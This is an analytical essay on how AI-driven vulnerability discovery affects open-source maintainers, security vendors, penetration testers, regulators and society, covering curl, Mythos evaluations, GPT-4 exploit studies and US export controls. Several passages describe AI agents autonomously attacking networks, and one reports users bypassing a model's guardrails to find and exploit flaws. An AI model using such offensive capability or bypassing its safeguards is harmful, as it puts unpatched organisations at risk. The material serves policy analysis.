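Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, became the best-known example of a project flooded with worthless AI-written reports, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. He said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. If checking one report takes two hours, maintainers would spend about 13 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 40 hours when 5% are.

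By spring, Stenberg said the worthless reports had mostly stopped, but good ones, usually written with the help of AI, were arriving so fast that they took him hours a day. Good reports can be more tiring than bad ones because a maintainer can close a false report after checking it, while a real flaw needs a patch, a test, a release and an announcement. Fixing these flaws makes users safer, but the maintainers do the extra work and get none of the bounty money.

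Forescout's tests show that the number of false reports maintainers receive depends heavily on the person who runs the model. Its researchers ran an AI framework on OpenNDS, and it produced 72 alerts. The framework discarded 66 as false, a second AI agent ruled out four more, and the remaining two were real vulnerabilities. A user in a hurry could have skipped this filtering and sent the maintainers all 72 alerts.

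The choice of model matters too. In a related test on an older version of OpenNDS, Forescout ran eight models five times each. Four of them produced false or unexploitable findings in all five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of its five runs, including one that Forescout's own experts had missed. A maintainer who receives a confident report can't easily tell whether a reliable model wrote it, so a published tool for finding flaws may take up a great deal of a project's time even if no attacker uses it.

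Finding flaws has become much faster than dealing with them. Mosk cites Anthropic's statement that its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Schneier also complains that almost none of the flaws the project found had patches at the time of Anthropic's update. The large firms in Mosk's study kept up with the flaws they disclosed, but they have paid engineers, so their record doesn't show that a team of three volunteers could do the same.

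Some of the extra work may move from large firms to other software makers. Outside researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other makers' code. They had moved to code where the firms' own AI was not already finding everything. This helps users of neglected software but adds work for its maintainers.

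AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while maintainers fix it. Open-source projects often handle serious flaws under an *embargo*, in which they privately tell the organisations that distribute their software about the flaw, prepare the fix with them and publish it on an agreed day. Schneier quotes Simon Willison's comment that embargoes appear incompatible with AI agents that can find a flaw from a rumour. A shorter embargo would leave less time for leaks, but it would also give volunteers with day jobs less time to write a working patch.

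## Security vendors and professional testers

When AI finds more flaws, it creates unpaid work for volunteer maintainers but gives security vendors something to sell. A *security vendor* sells protection for computer systems, such as antivirus software, network monitoring or penetration tests. Authors who list the affected groups usually count vendors only as winners, as Singer and colleagues did with Incalmo, although a new tool may replace something a vendor sells. They also tend to group penetration testers with the companies that sell the tests. But if an agent does half of the testers' work, the company may earn more while the testers earn less.

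### What vendors gain

The most direct gain is cheaper testing. Happe and Cito tried their agent on a company-style network and concluded that the cost of running a model compared favourably with that of human testers. A vendor that charges a fixed price per test keeps the saving until competitors cut their prices, after which customers get most of it.

Vendors can also use published attacks to improve their products. The logs of an AI-led attack show which commands the agent issued, in what order and how fast. From these, a vendor might learn that an agent tends to try one stolen password on every machine within a minute, and write a rule to detect this. A rule that looks for the agent's exact commands will soon stop working because, as Happe and colleagues point out, these agents do not act the same way on every run and users can swap the model. A rule based on the general pattern will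 work for longer, but it may also raise a false alarm when an administrator runs a harmless script.

Alarming results also raise demand. Palo Alto Networks, a large vendor, said more than 1,200 customers contacted it after Anthropic announced Mythos, leading to 800 meetings in six weeks, according to Benzinga. In a June statement published with the company's quarterly results, its chief executive said advances in AI had made cybersecurity more urgent (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

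CrowdStrike, whose software watches customers' computers for intruders, credits the same event for its growth. In the quarter that ended on 30 April, its yearly subscription revenue grew by $256 million, 32% more than it had added a year earlier. CrowdStrike (2026) called this "the Mythos moment". But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so only the last 23 days of the quarter followed the announcement. The next two quarters are better evidence. CrowdStrike added $333 million in the first and $419 million in the second, up 51% and 58% on the year before. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed the latest rise to customers who moved more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence.

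The revenue security vendors earn because of a publication is not in itself a benefit to society, because customers pay it. If a hospital spends $100,000 on monitoring after reading an alarming paper, the payment only transfers money from the hospital to the vendor. Society gains if the monitoring prevents enough damage to justify its cost, and loses if the hospital bought it because of an exaggerated claim.

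### Share prices after Anthropic's announcements

In early 2026, many investors treated AI security tools as a threat to security vendors. On 20 February, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) explained that older scanners compare code with a database of rules about common flaws. Anthropic said its model Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

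Cybersecurity shares fell that Friday and the following Monday. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security tool sends cybersecurity stocks tumbling* relays Bloomberg's figures for the Friday, and *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the US think tank CSIS, gives figures for both days. The shares fell again on 27 March, after Fortune reported a leak about Mythos, according to CNBC figures relayed by the news site NCT. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks shares rose on 7 April, when Anthropic officially announced the model and named both companies as partners, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*.

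| Date in 2026 | News | Change in share price that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 February | Launch of Claude Code Security | CrowdStrike −8%, Okta −9.2%, SailPoint −9.4%, JFrog nearly −25% |
| 23 February | Next trading day | CrowdStrike and Zscaler −9% to −11%, Palo Alto Networks −2% to −3% |
| 27 March | Leak about Mythos | Tenable −9%; CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler about −6% |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | CrowdStrike +6.2%, Palo Alto Networks nearly +5% |

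(For 23 February, the larger falls are from CSIS and the smaller ones from CNBC, as relayed by Digital Today.)

A one-day price move can show that investors have changed their minds about a company's future profits. To estimate how much of the move is due to a piece of news, economists subtract the part they would expect from the market as a whole:

**abnormal return = the share's return − β × the market's return**

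Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a share with a β of 1.2 falls by 8% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its abnormal return is −6.8%. The figures in the table are raw changes, without this correction.

Other news can still distort the result. Palo Alto Networks had published a weak quarterly report earlier in the week of the February launch, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*, and general software companies such as Atlassian and Workday also fell that week. Security shares had already been falling. Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) reported that a fund of these shares fell by as much as 3.8% on 20 February, bringing its loss for the year to 14%. The fund must therefore have lost more than 10% before the launch.

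Investors also sold shares in companies that the tool hardly competes with. Okta manages logins and CrowdStrike looks for intruders, and both jobs are still needed when programmers write safer code. Barclays called the sell-off "incongruent" because it didn't see the tool as a competitor to any company it covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). The research firm Forrester thought the reaction was partly right. In *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, it singled out the fall of JFrog, which sells tools that companies use to manage and secure software as they build it. Forrester's focus on JFrog seems sound, since a model provider that scans code competes most directly with companies that sell code scanning.

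The reactions to Mythos are even harder to interpret. Security shares rose on 7 April, but many dropped sharply two days later. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* cited reports that attributed the drop to the same announcement. Better AI attacks could make customers buy more protection or make existing protection obsolete, and investors apparently changed their minds about which effect mattered more.

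The losses did not last. The fund that fell on 27 March had recovered within about a week, according to TradingPedia's *UBS flags cybersecurity pullback as entry point despite AI attack fears* (2026). Between April and June, CrowdStrike's shares gained 95% and Palo Alto Networks' gained 113%, according to CNBC figures reported by Benzinga. Yet CrowdStrike's shares fell by 9% in early June, right after good quarterly results, because investors had expected even more (Moadel, *CrowdStrike Sinks 9% as Earnings Beat Falls Short of Lofty Expectations*, 2026).

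These share prices don't measure whether customers became safer. They also concern a new product and an unusually famous model, so there is no reason to expect an academic paper to have effects of that size. Small testing firms and freelance testers are left out because they have no publicly traded shares.

### The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks

Vendors that profit from alarm have a reason to publish alarming figures. In a well-known case, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April 2025, stated in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Michael Siegel and a colleague at MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote it with two people at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

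The team examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 81% of them to criminal groups that used AI. This method classifies groups rather than individual attacks. If three groups carried out 80 of 100 attacks, and each had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, the method would attribute 80% of the attacks to groups that used AI, even if AI had made no difference to any of the break-ins.

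In autumn 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper ridiculous. He objected that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that the claim contradicted what he saw from monitoring many of these groups himself. He also pointed out that it counted Emotet, an old malware family that he said had been gone for years, as AI-driven.

MIT Sloan took the paper offline and posted a notice that the authors were revising it. Siegel told the technology news site The Register that they had received comments and were working on an updated version. He described the main points as the growing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need to measure it, and the steps companies could take to prepare. Those points are reasonable but much weaker than the claim in the subtitle.

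Safe Security's interests may not have caused the error, since academics also like striking results. But a vendor has little reason to double-check a figure that helps its sales, and the university's name made this one more believable. A clinic that trusted the figure might have bought a product to defend against AI attacks before fixing its old passwords.

A year later, in December 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, gave a similar figure, saying that almost half of the attacks the company tracks were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, noted that CrowdStrike seemed to be benefiting from the danger. The figure is more plausible than the earlier one because the company sees real attacks on its customers and criminals were using AI much more by then. However, "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written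 email to a break-in that an agent carried out alone. Without a definition, buyers can't tell whether they need new defences or can rely on the ones they have.

Vendors also publish offensive capability results. In April 2026, XBOW, a start-up that sells an AI agent for penetration tests, published *Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All*, an article about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Like the model providers' warnings, such an article is also an advertisement, so readers need to see how the company tested the model.

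### Automated tests and the people who used to do them

XBOW competes with large companies such as Amazon, which made its own automated penetration-testing service generally available in March 2026. It may also compete with free tools. Happe and colleagues credit XBOW with a success rate of 84.62% on its own benchmark, but the article they cite is called *Building the Leading Open-Source Pentesting Agent*, so the score may be that of a free agent tested on XBOW's benchmark. If so, it suggests that vendors of automated testing already face the same competition from free tools as vendors of human testing.

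Much of a tester's work is easy to automate because it is repetitive. Happe and Cito cite industry studies in which over 90% of the world's 1,000 largest companies used Microsoft's Active Directory to manage their users' logins. Testers can apply what they learn at one company to the next, and language models are good at recognising such patterns. But the models' results vary from run to run, some customers don't want to send confidential data to a model provider, and it is unclear who is responsible when an agent damages a system. These problems are reasons to keep a person in charge of the test, but they may not require a whole team.

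Authors often justify automation by citing a shortage of staff. ISC2, a professional association, estimates that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity experts. The number of open jobs may be lower, because some organisations need testers they can't afford. Automation can help those organisations, but it can also take paying clients away from testers.

Whether human testers lose work overall depends on how many more tests customers buy. If an agent saves a share *s* of the human time per test, the number of tests has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*) to keep the total human time the same. Customers would have to buy two and a half times as many tests if agents saved 60% of the time, and ten times as many if they saved 90%. Small organisations that have never paid for a test could provide some of that growth, but many of them may choose fully automated tests.

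Freelance bounty hunters have already lost some chances to earn bounties. After curl stopped paying for reports, people kept sending about as many as before, so its maintainers now get that work for free. Freelancers may also have lost bounties at the Glasswing firms, where Mosk found that outsiders reported fewer flaws. Neither case shows how their income changed.

Happe and colleagues worry most about beginners. They report that by 2025 research agents could match junior testers. Juniors usually learn by running basic scans, sorting alerts and reading logs. If agents do all of this, companies save money now but train fewer of the experts they will need later to notice an agent's mistakes. No single company has much reason to pay for that training, because the people it trains can leave for a competitor. Beginners who learn only to operate an agent may also miss the ethical training that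 testers traditionally receive alongside technical skills.

Experienced testers could lose skills too. Happe and colleagues cite medical studies in which doctors who relied on AI diagnoses became less able to work without them. A tester who has stopped practising may approve a destructive command because the agent recommended it, which would defeat the purpose of requiring human approval. Happe and colleagues also quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that people supervising automated systems were relying on skills they had gained by doing the work manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

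This argument is plausible, but it draws on evidence from other professions and gives no figures for testers' jobs or pay. Demand may also shift to different work. According to *CrowdStrike Aktie explodiert um 13,5%*, an article on a German investor site, Kurtz said that customers without a standing contract now have to wait for emergency help after an attack. He has an interest in selling such contracts. If he is right, experienced break-in investigators are in short supply, but that does little for a beginner whose first job has gone to an AI agent.

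Happe and colleagues recommend that governments create other ways to train beginners and treat supervising AI as a distinct skill. Authors can help on a smaller scale by listing testers separately from vendors and by publishing exercises in which students have to find the agent's mistakes.

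## Policymakers and regulators

Governments can train new testers, restrict a model, set security rules for hospitals and banks, or urge everyone to install updates faster. To choose well, officials need to know what AI can do to computer systems. Few can test that themselves, so they rely on published results. A misleading result can lead them to restrict something harmless or ignore something dangerous.

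### What officials need from a capability result

Officials need to know how often an AI system succeeded, at which tasks and in how many attempts. The claim that "AI can hack company networks" is true of an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts and of one that succeeds 99 times, but the two call for different policies.

A human baseline shows regulators how much an AI adds to what attackers can already do. Without one, they may mistake any successful AI attack for a new danger. If a beginner with free tools can break into the same server as the AI in ten minutes, for example, restricting the AI would hardly slow down criminals.

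The target in a test has to be realistic, because an agent that nobody tries to stop looks more dangerous than it would be on a monitored network. Poor tests can also make a model look too safe, as they did with Sonnet 4 when it ran in the attack systems that came before Incalmo.

Other people also have to be able to check the result. The withdrawal of the MIT ransomware paper showed that a famous university's name is no substitute for such checks.

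### GPT-4 and 15 one-day vulnerabilities

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) is still cited for its test of an AI agent on 15 flaws in open-source software. The agent was given public descriptions of the flaws and attacked isolated copies of the software. With GPT-4, it exploited 87% of the flaws. With nine other models it exploited none, and two open-source vulnerability scanners also found none.

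The 87% is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because five independent attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The higher figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one when the first failed attempt sets off an alarm. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. The result was therefore mainly a warning to owners who were slow to patch.

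No humans took the test. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert costs $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes per flaw, or $25, compared with $8.80 in model fees per successful exploit. They acknowledged that these were estimates. But when three of the four authors later helped build a benchmark from 40 other flaws, people typically took five to 24 hours to set up the software and reproduce each exploit. The tasks aren't the same, because that time includes set-up, but half an hour may have been far too short. If so, the paper understated how much cheaper the AI was. The scanners were also a poor baseline, because they couldn't be used on several of the flaws.

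Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, doubted in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that GPT-4 had worked out the attacks itself. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official US vulnerability database. The agent could search the web, so it may have found and run them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Gregory (2024) raised further doubts, including about whether the agent had worked without human help.

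Rohlf's objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 had a new skill, but weaker against the claim that it was dangerous. An exploit the agent copied from a website does just as much harm to a clinic with an unpatched server. The difference matters to officials, though, because if agents mostly run exploits that are already public, faster patching helps more than restricting models.

Nobody could settle the question from the paper, because Fang and colleagues released neither the code nor the prompt. They said they had told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and that OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompt publicly. They also noted that other papers had withheld details for ethical reasons. They offered the prompt on request, a loose kind of gated access. Rohlf replied that releasing the details would have put nobody at risk, since attackers probably had similar tools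 already, and that secrecy mainly deprives defenders of information.

The paper supports both sides. The agent had only 91 lines of code, and the researchers stressed its simplicity, so a competent attacker could have built something similar. But they suspected that the prompt was the main reason their agent did better than another team's, which would make it the part most worth protecting. They also complained that they couldn't explain the gap properly because the other team hadn't released its details. Their own readers had the same problem. For example, the paper says GPT-4 correctly identified 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five out of nine does, but readers can't tell what happened without the records.

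Public accounts of the result conflicted. The technology site ITPro reported it under the headline *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Two years later, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeated the 87% figure and described the scanners as commercial products, although both were open source. An official who read only the survey's summary would not have learned that the agent had five attempts at each flaw and could search the web.

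Later work was easier to check. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) published the data and code for its benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications. When given descriptions of the flaws, the best agent, using the newer model GPT-4o, exploited 13% of them in five attempts according to the abstract and introduction, but 25% according to the results section. The benchmark also had errors, which the open data made it possible to find. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites an audit's estimate that fixing them lowered the best score with descriptions from about 57.5% to 12.5%. An official who used the uncorrected score would have overestimated the agents' success rate more than fourfold.

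The drop from 87% to 13% shows that 15 flaws were too few to support a general claim about what AI can exploit. It doesn't refute the 2024 paper, because the flaws and the model were different.

The broader warning has held up better than the evidence for it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help, although Anthropic was testing its own model. Rohlf was right that the 2024 paper didn't prove its case. But he also claimed, without measurements of his own, that AI helped defenders orders of magnitude more than attackers. He was writing about 2024 models, and an official who treated his conclusion as permanent would have been unprepared two years later.

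### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that does not sell AI models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

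With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). Still, one complete run shows that the model can do it. AISI also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money might do better.

The human baseline is weaker because AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for the attack but doesn't report having timed anyone. Officials can use the estimate to judge roughly how much skilled labour the model could replace, but it doesn't show that the model beats human experts.

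AISI notes that the target network had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

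Outsiders would find the test hard to repeat because Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model. They can read AISI's separate paper about the network, but they have to trust the institute's account of the runs.

Based on its measurements, AISI told organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, and pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic protection. This advice is good whether the true success rate is 10% or 60%, so there was little danger of overreacting.

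The result was out of date within weeks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports AISI's figures for a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The latest models exceeded even the newer trend, though AISI doesn't know whether the jump will continue. If a law takes a year to pass, capabilities would grow almost threefold in that year at the older rate and almost sixfold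 at the newer one. A law that relies on a fixed score could therefore be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

A high score on a security benchmark also doesn't mean that damage will follow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks but caused no catastrophe after its launch. Officials who expected such a score to lead to immediate disaster were wrong, although a few quiet weeks can't prove that a model is safe.

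### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments tried to control attack software long before AI agents existed. Some 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added to the controlled items *intrusion software*, which is roughly software for breaking into computers. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation contains similar controls.

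Export licensing rules can delay security research, which often crosses borders. If a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product and needs an export licence to send the company an exploit as proof, the company stays vulnerable while she waits. Happe and colleagues report that critics objected to the rules' effect on this kind of work, including cross-border vulnerability sharing and international bug bounties.

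Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors protested the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software from 2015 to 2017. The US declined to implement the controls as originally written, and the member states narrowed them to allow benign security work. Happe and colleagues conclude that any future export rule should explicitly exempt research, define the controlled items narrowly and be drafted with security experts. They also concede that criminals will ignore such rules and that work can move to countries without them.

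Better capability tests would not have prevented this mistake, because the drafters also needed to know who used such tools and how much defensive work a licence would delay.

The EU's AI Act relies more directly on testing. As Happe and colleagues read it, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks have to evaluate them for misuse, which implies testing their hacking abilities before release. The Act exempts systems built only for research, but Happe and colleagues think an agent released under an open-source licence might count as "put into service" and lose that exemption if it is classified as high-risk. Publishing the clinic agent's code could therefore change the team's legal position as well as the risk to clinics.

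### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department sent it. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

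Press reports give two reasons. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. Better guardrails would help with bypasses but not with unauthorised access.

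News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. The legal fight makes it hard to know how much the technical evidence mattered.

By Anthropic's account, the government's evidence was thin and presented only verbally. Someone had got Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. An official relying on the government's evidence would have had no success rate, no test on a difficult target and nothing that others could check. The most useful comparison was with what attackers could already do with other models, and it suggested that the bypass added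 little.

However, Anthropic had the most to lose, and its statement was incomplete. It mentioned only the discovery of flaws, but the company's later account of Amazon's findings included one case where Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw. The government may also have had information that it didn't share.

The restrictions ended in two stages. In late June, the government let about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Engadget). On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).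 In a letter described by the Financial Times, he said one reason for the decision was that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July but limited Mythos 5 to vetted US organisations.

Among defenders, organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to fix flaws lost their most powerful tool for about two weeks, and those outside the US waited longer. Penetration testers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable, because its guardrails already blocked most of their work, but programmers could no longer use it to write safer code. They could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

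Companies also had to find out whether their internal tools passed requests to the two models, and which employees were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the order could apply even to automated requests from a company's software. A security team that spends a week on this has less time for patching.

Homeland Security Newswire's article argues that the order undermined the White House's own plan for American companies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar AI. The article gives no count of the flaws that went unfixed, so the size of this harm is unknown.

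### Acting on incomplete evidence

Officials who wait for proof may act too late. Happe and colleagues cite the *Collingridge dilemma*, which holds that nobody can reliably assess a technology's effects while it is new, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to regulate. The June order could at least be reversed, whereas the release of an open-weight model cannot. The suspension also gave Anthropic time to train a classifier against the reported bypass, although it might have done so anyway.

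Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, no provider could release a new model, since every known guardrail can be bypassed. Companies may also become less willing to let outsiders test their models if a report can lead to a product being taken off the market overnight.

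An invented example shows how much the quality of evidence matters. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that leaving a dangerous one unrestricted costs society $100 million. Restricting a model prevents that harm but costs defenders $30 million, whether or not the model is dangerous. With no test, officials should restrict nothing, because the expected loss is $20 million per model, compared with $30 million if they restrict every model. A perfect test lets them restrict only the dangerous models, which cuts the expected loss to $6 million per model.

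Now suppose the test flags every dangerous model but also half of the harmless ones. Officials who follow it restrict 60% of all models, and the loss is $18 million, only slightly less than with no test. If the test flags more than 58% of harmless models, officials would do better to ignore it.

The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model costs society $1 billion, officials with no test should restrict every model, and a false alarm seems minor by comparison. People who fear attacks on hospitals and power grids can therefore reasonably accept evidence that others find too weak. But a restriction prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the June order harmed defenders and prevented very little, however large the possible harm.

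Researchers can reduce false alarms with almost no effort by putting important caveats in the abstract, which is all that many officials and journalists will read. Fang and colleagues, for example, could have put the 40% beside the 87% in their abstract and mentioned that the agent could search the web.

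## Society at large: whether attackers or defenders gain more

Officials who restrict a model expect it to help attackers more than defenders. Researchers who publish an attack tool usually expect the opposite, and they defend that view with some or all of three claims: attackers already have comparable means, so publication adds little harm; such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers; and the benefits reach the people who bear the added risk.

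If attackers gain nothing from a paper, how the benefits are spread hardly matters. If they do gain something, defenders have to gain more, and even then, the paper that makes a bank safer may harm a hospital's patients.

### Whether attackers already have comparable means

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe and colleagues argue that criminals already use language models, so researchers can no longer contain the threat, and that defenders can only benefit from understanding it. But they report that the unrestricted models people could run on their own machines were not good enough to take over a Linux system. The better models were expensive and had guardrails, though imperfect ones. So although criminals had language models, they may not have had anything that worked as well as the agent the researchers were releasing.

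*PentestChain* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It describes an automated penetration tester that runs on free-tier language models. The tool only coordinates publicly documented exploits, so the paper describes the added risk as one of "accessibility and scale, not of capability". This is a fair description, but accessibility and scale can cause most of the damage. A criminal who goes from breaking into one clinic a week to breaking into 20 harms 19 more clinics each week without learning any new technique.

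In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that how much a publication helps attackers depends on two factors. The first is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. The second is whether they could understand and apply the published version. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

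Publishing an attack agent probably does little for a state intelligence agency, which can build most such agents itself. Someone who can't install the software doesn't gain either. Publication does help criminals who can run other people's code and know how to make money from a break-in, but have no research team. These are also the attackers a small clinic has most reason to fear, so publication can put the clinic at greater risk even if spies could already do the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone.

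Who gains from a publication depends on what it includes. An original insight helps skilled attackers who were close to finding it themselves. Code matters more to attackers with less skill, since an expert could rebuild the tool from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Authors often add that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count in the decision to publish, and tell researchers to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose a criminal needs 100 days to build an attack agent, and each of ten papers saves nine of those days. Each author can truthfully say that their paper saves less than a tenth of the work, but together the papers cut the time to ten days.

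The rule is persuasive when other researchers would follow it too. An author who is sure a rival will publish anyway has a better excuse for not following it, but should have some evidence of the rival's plans, because otherwise anyone could use that excuse.

### What attackers have taken from published tools

Attackers were using public attack tools long before AI agents existed. Litvak's *The OST map* searched a database of millions of malware samples for code from such tools and mapped which malware families had adopted it. The study covered 129 open-source tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020), and considered users from minor malware gangs to state hackers. NCSC's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools*, by government agencies from five countries, describes how hostile actors had used public tools, though some of these, such as the remote-access trojan JBiFrost,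 were hardly research publications.

In 2020 the security firm Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware. The most common tools on them were Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, which penetration testers also use, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Some of those servers may have belonged to authorised testers. But *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a practitioner's blog post, reports that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran clearly cracked copies, even though the maker vetted its buyers.

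These studies confirm that attackers use public tools, but they don't measure how many attacks would have failed without them. A gang that uses Metasploit might otherwise have written its own software, but that would have taken time and money. Critics of free release think defenders should make attackers spend both, as Litvak (2020) explains in *VB2020*. Even a gang that would eventually have written its own tools can attack more people if public tools let it start sooner.

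The evidence about AI agents is thinner, and much of it is talk rather than confirmed attacks. HexStrike-AI, an open-source framework that connects language models to ordinary hacking tools, appeared in 2025. The security firm Check Point soon reported that people on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Such posts are evidence of interest but don't confirm a break-in, because the people writing them may exaggerate to impress others or to sell something.

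Press and vendor reports can be unreliable too. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* notes that reports about an attack campaign called FortiBleed mentioned another open-source agent, CyberStrike, but it advises caution because some of those references came from marketing material. This warning is more credible because Resecurity sells security services itself.

Not every alarming report should be counted as evidence that attackers are using AI. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site while testing it. There was no criminal campaign, so the case shows only that researchers could build such software.

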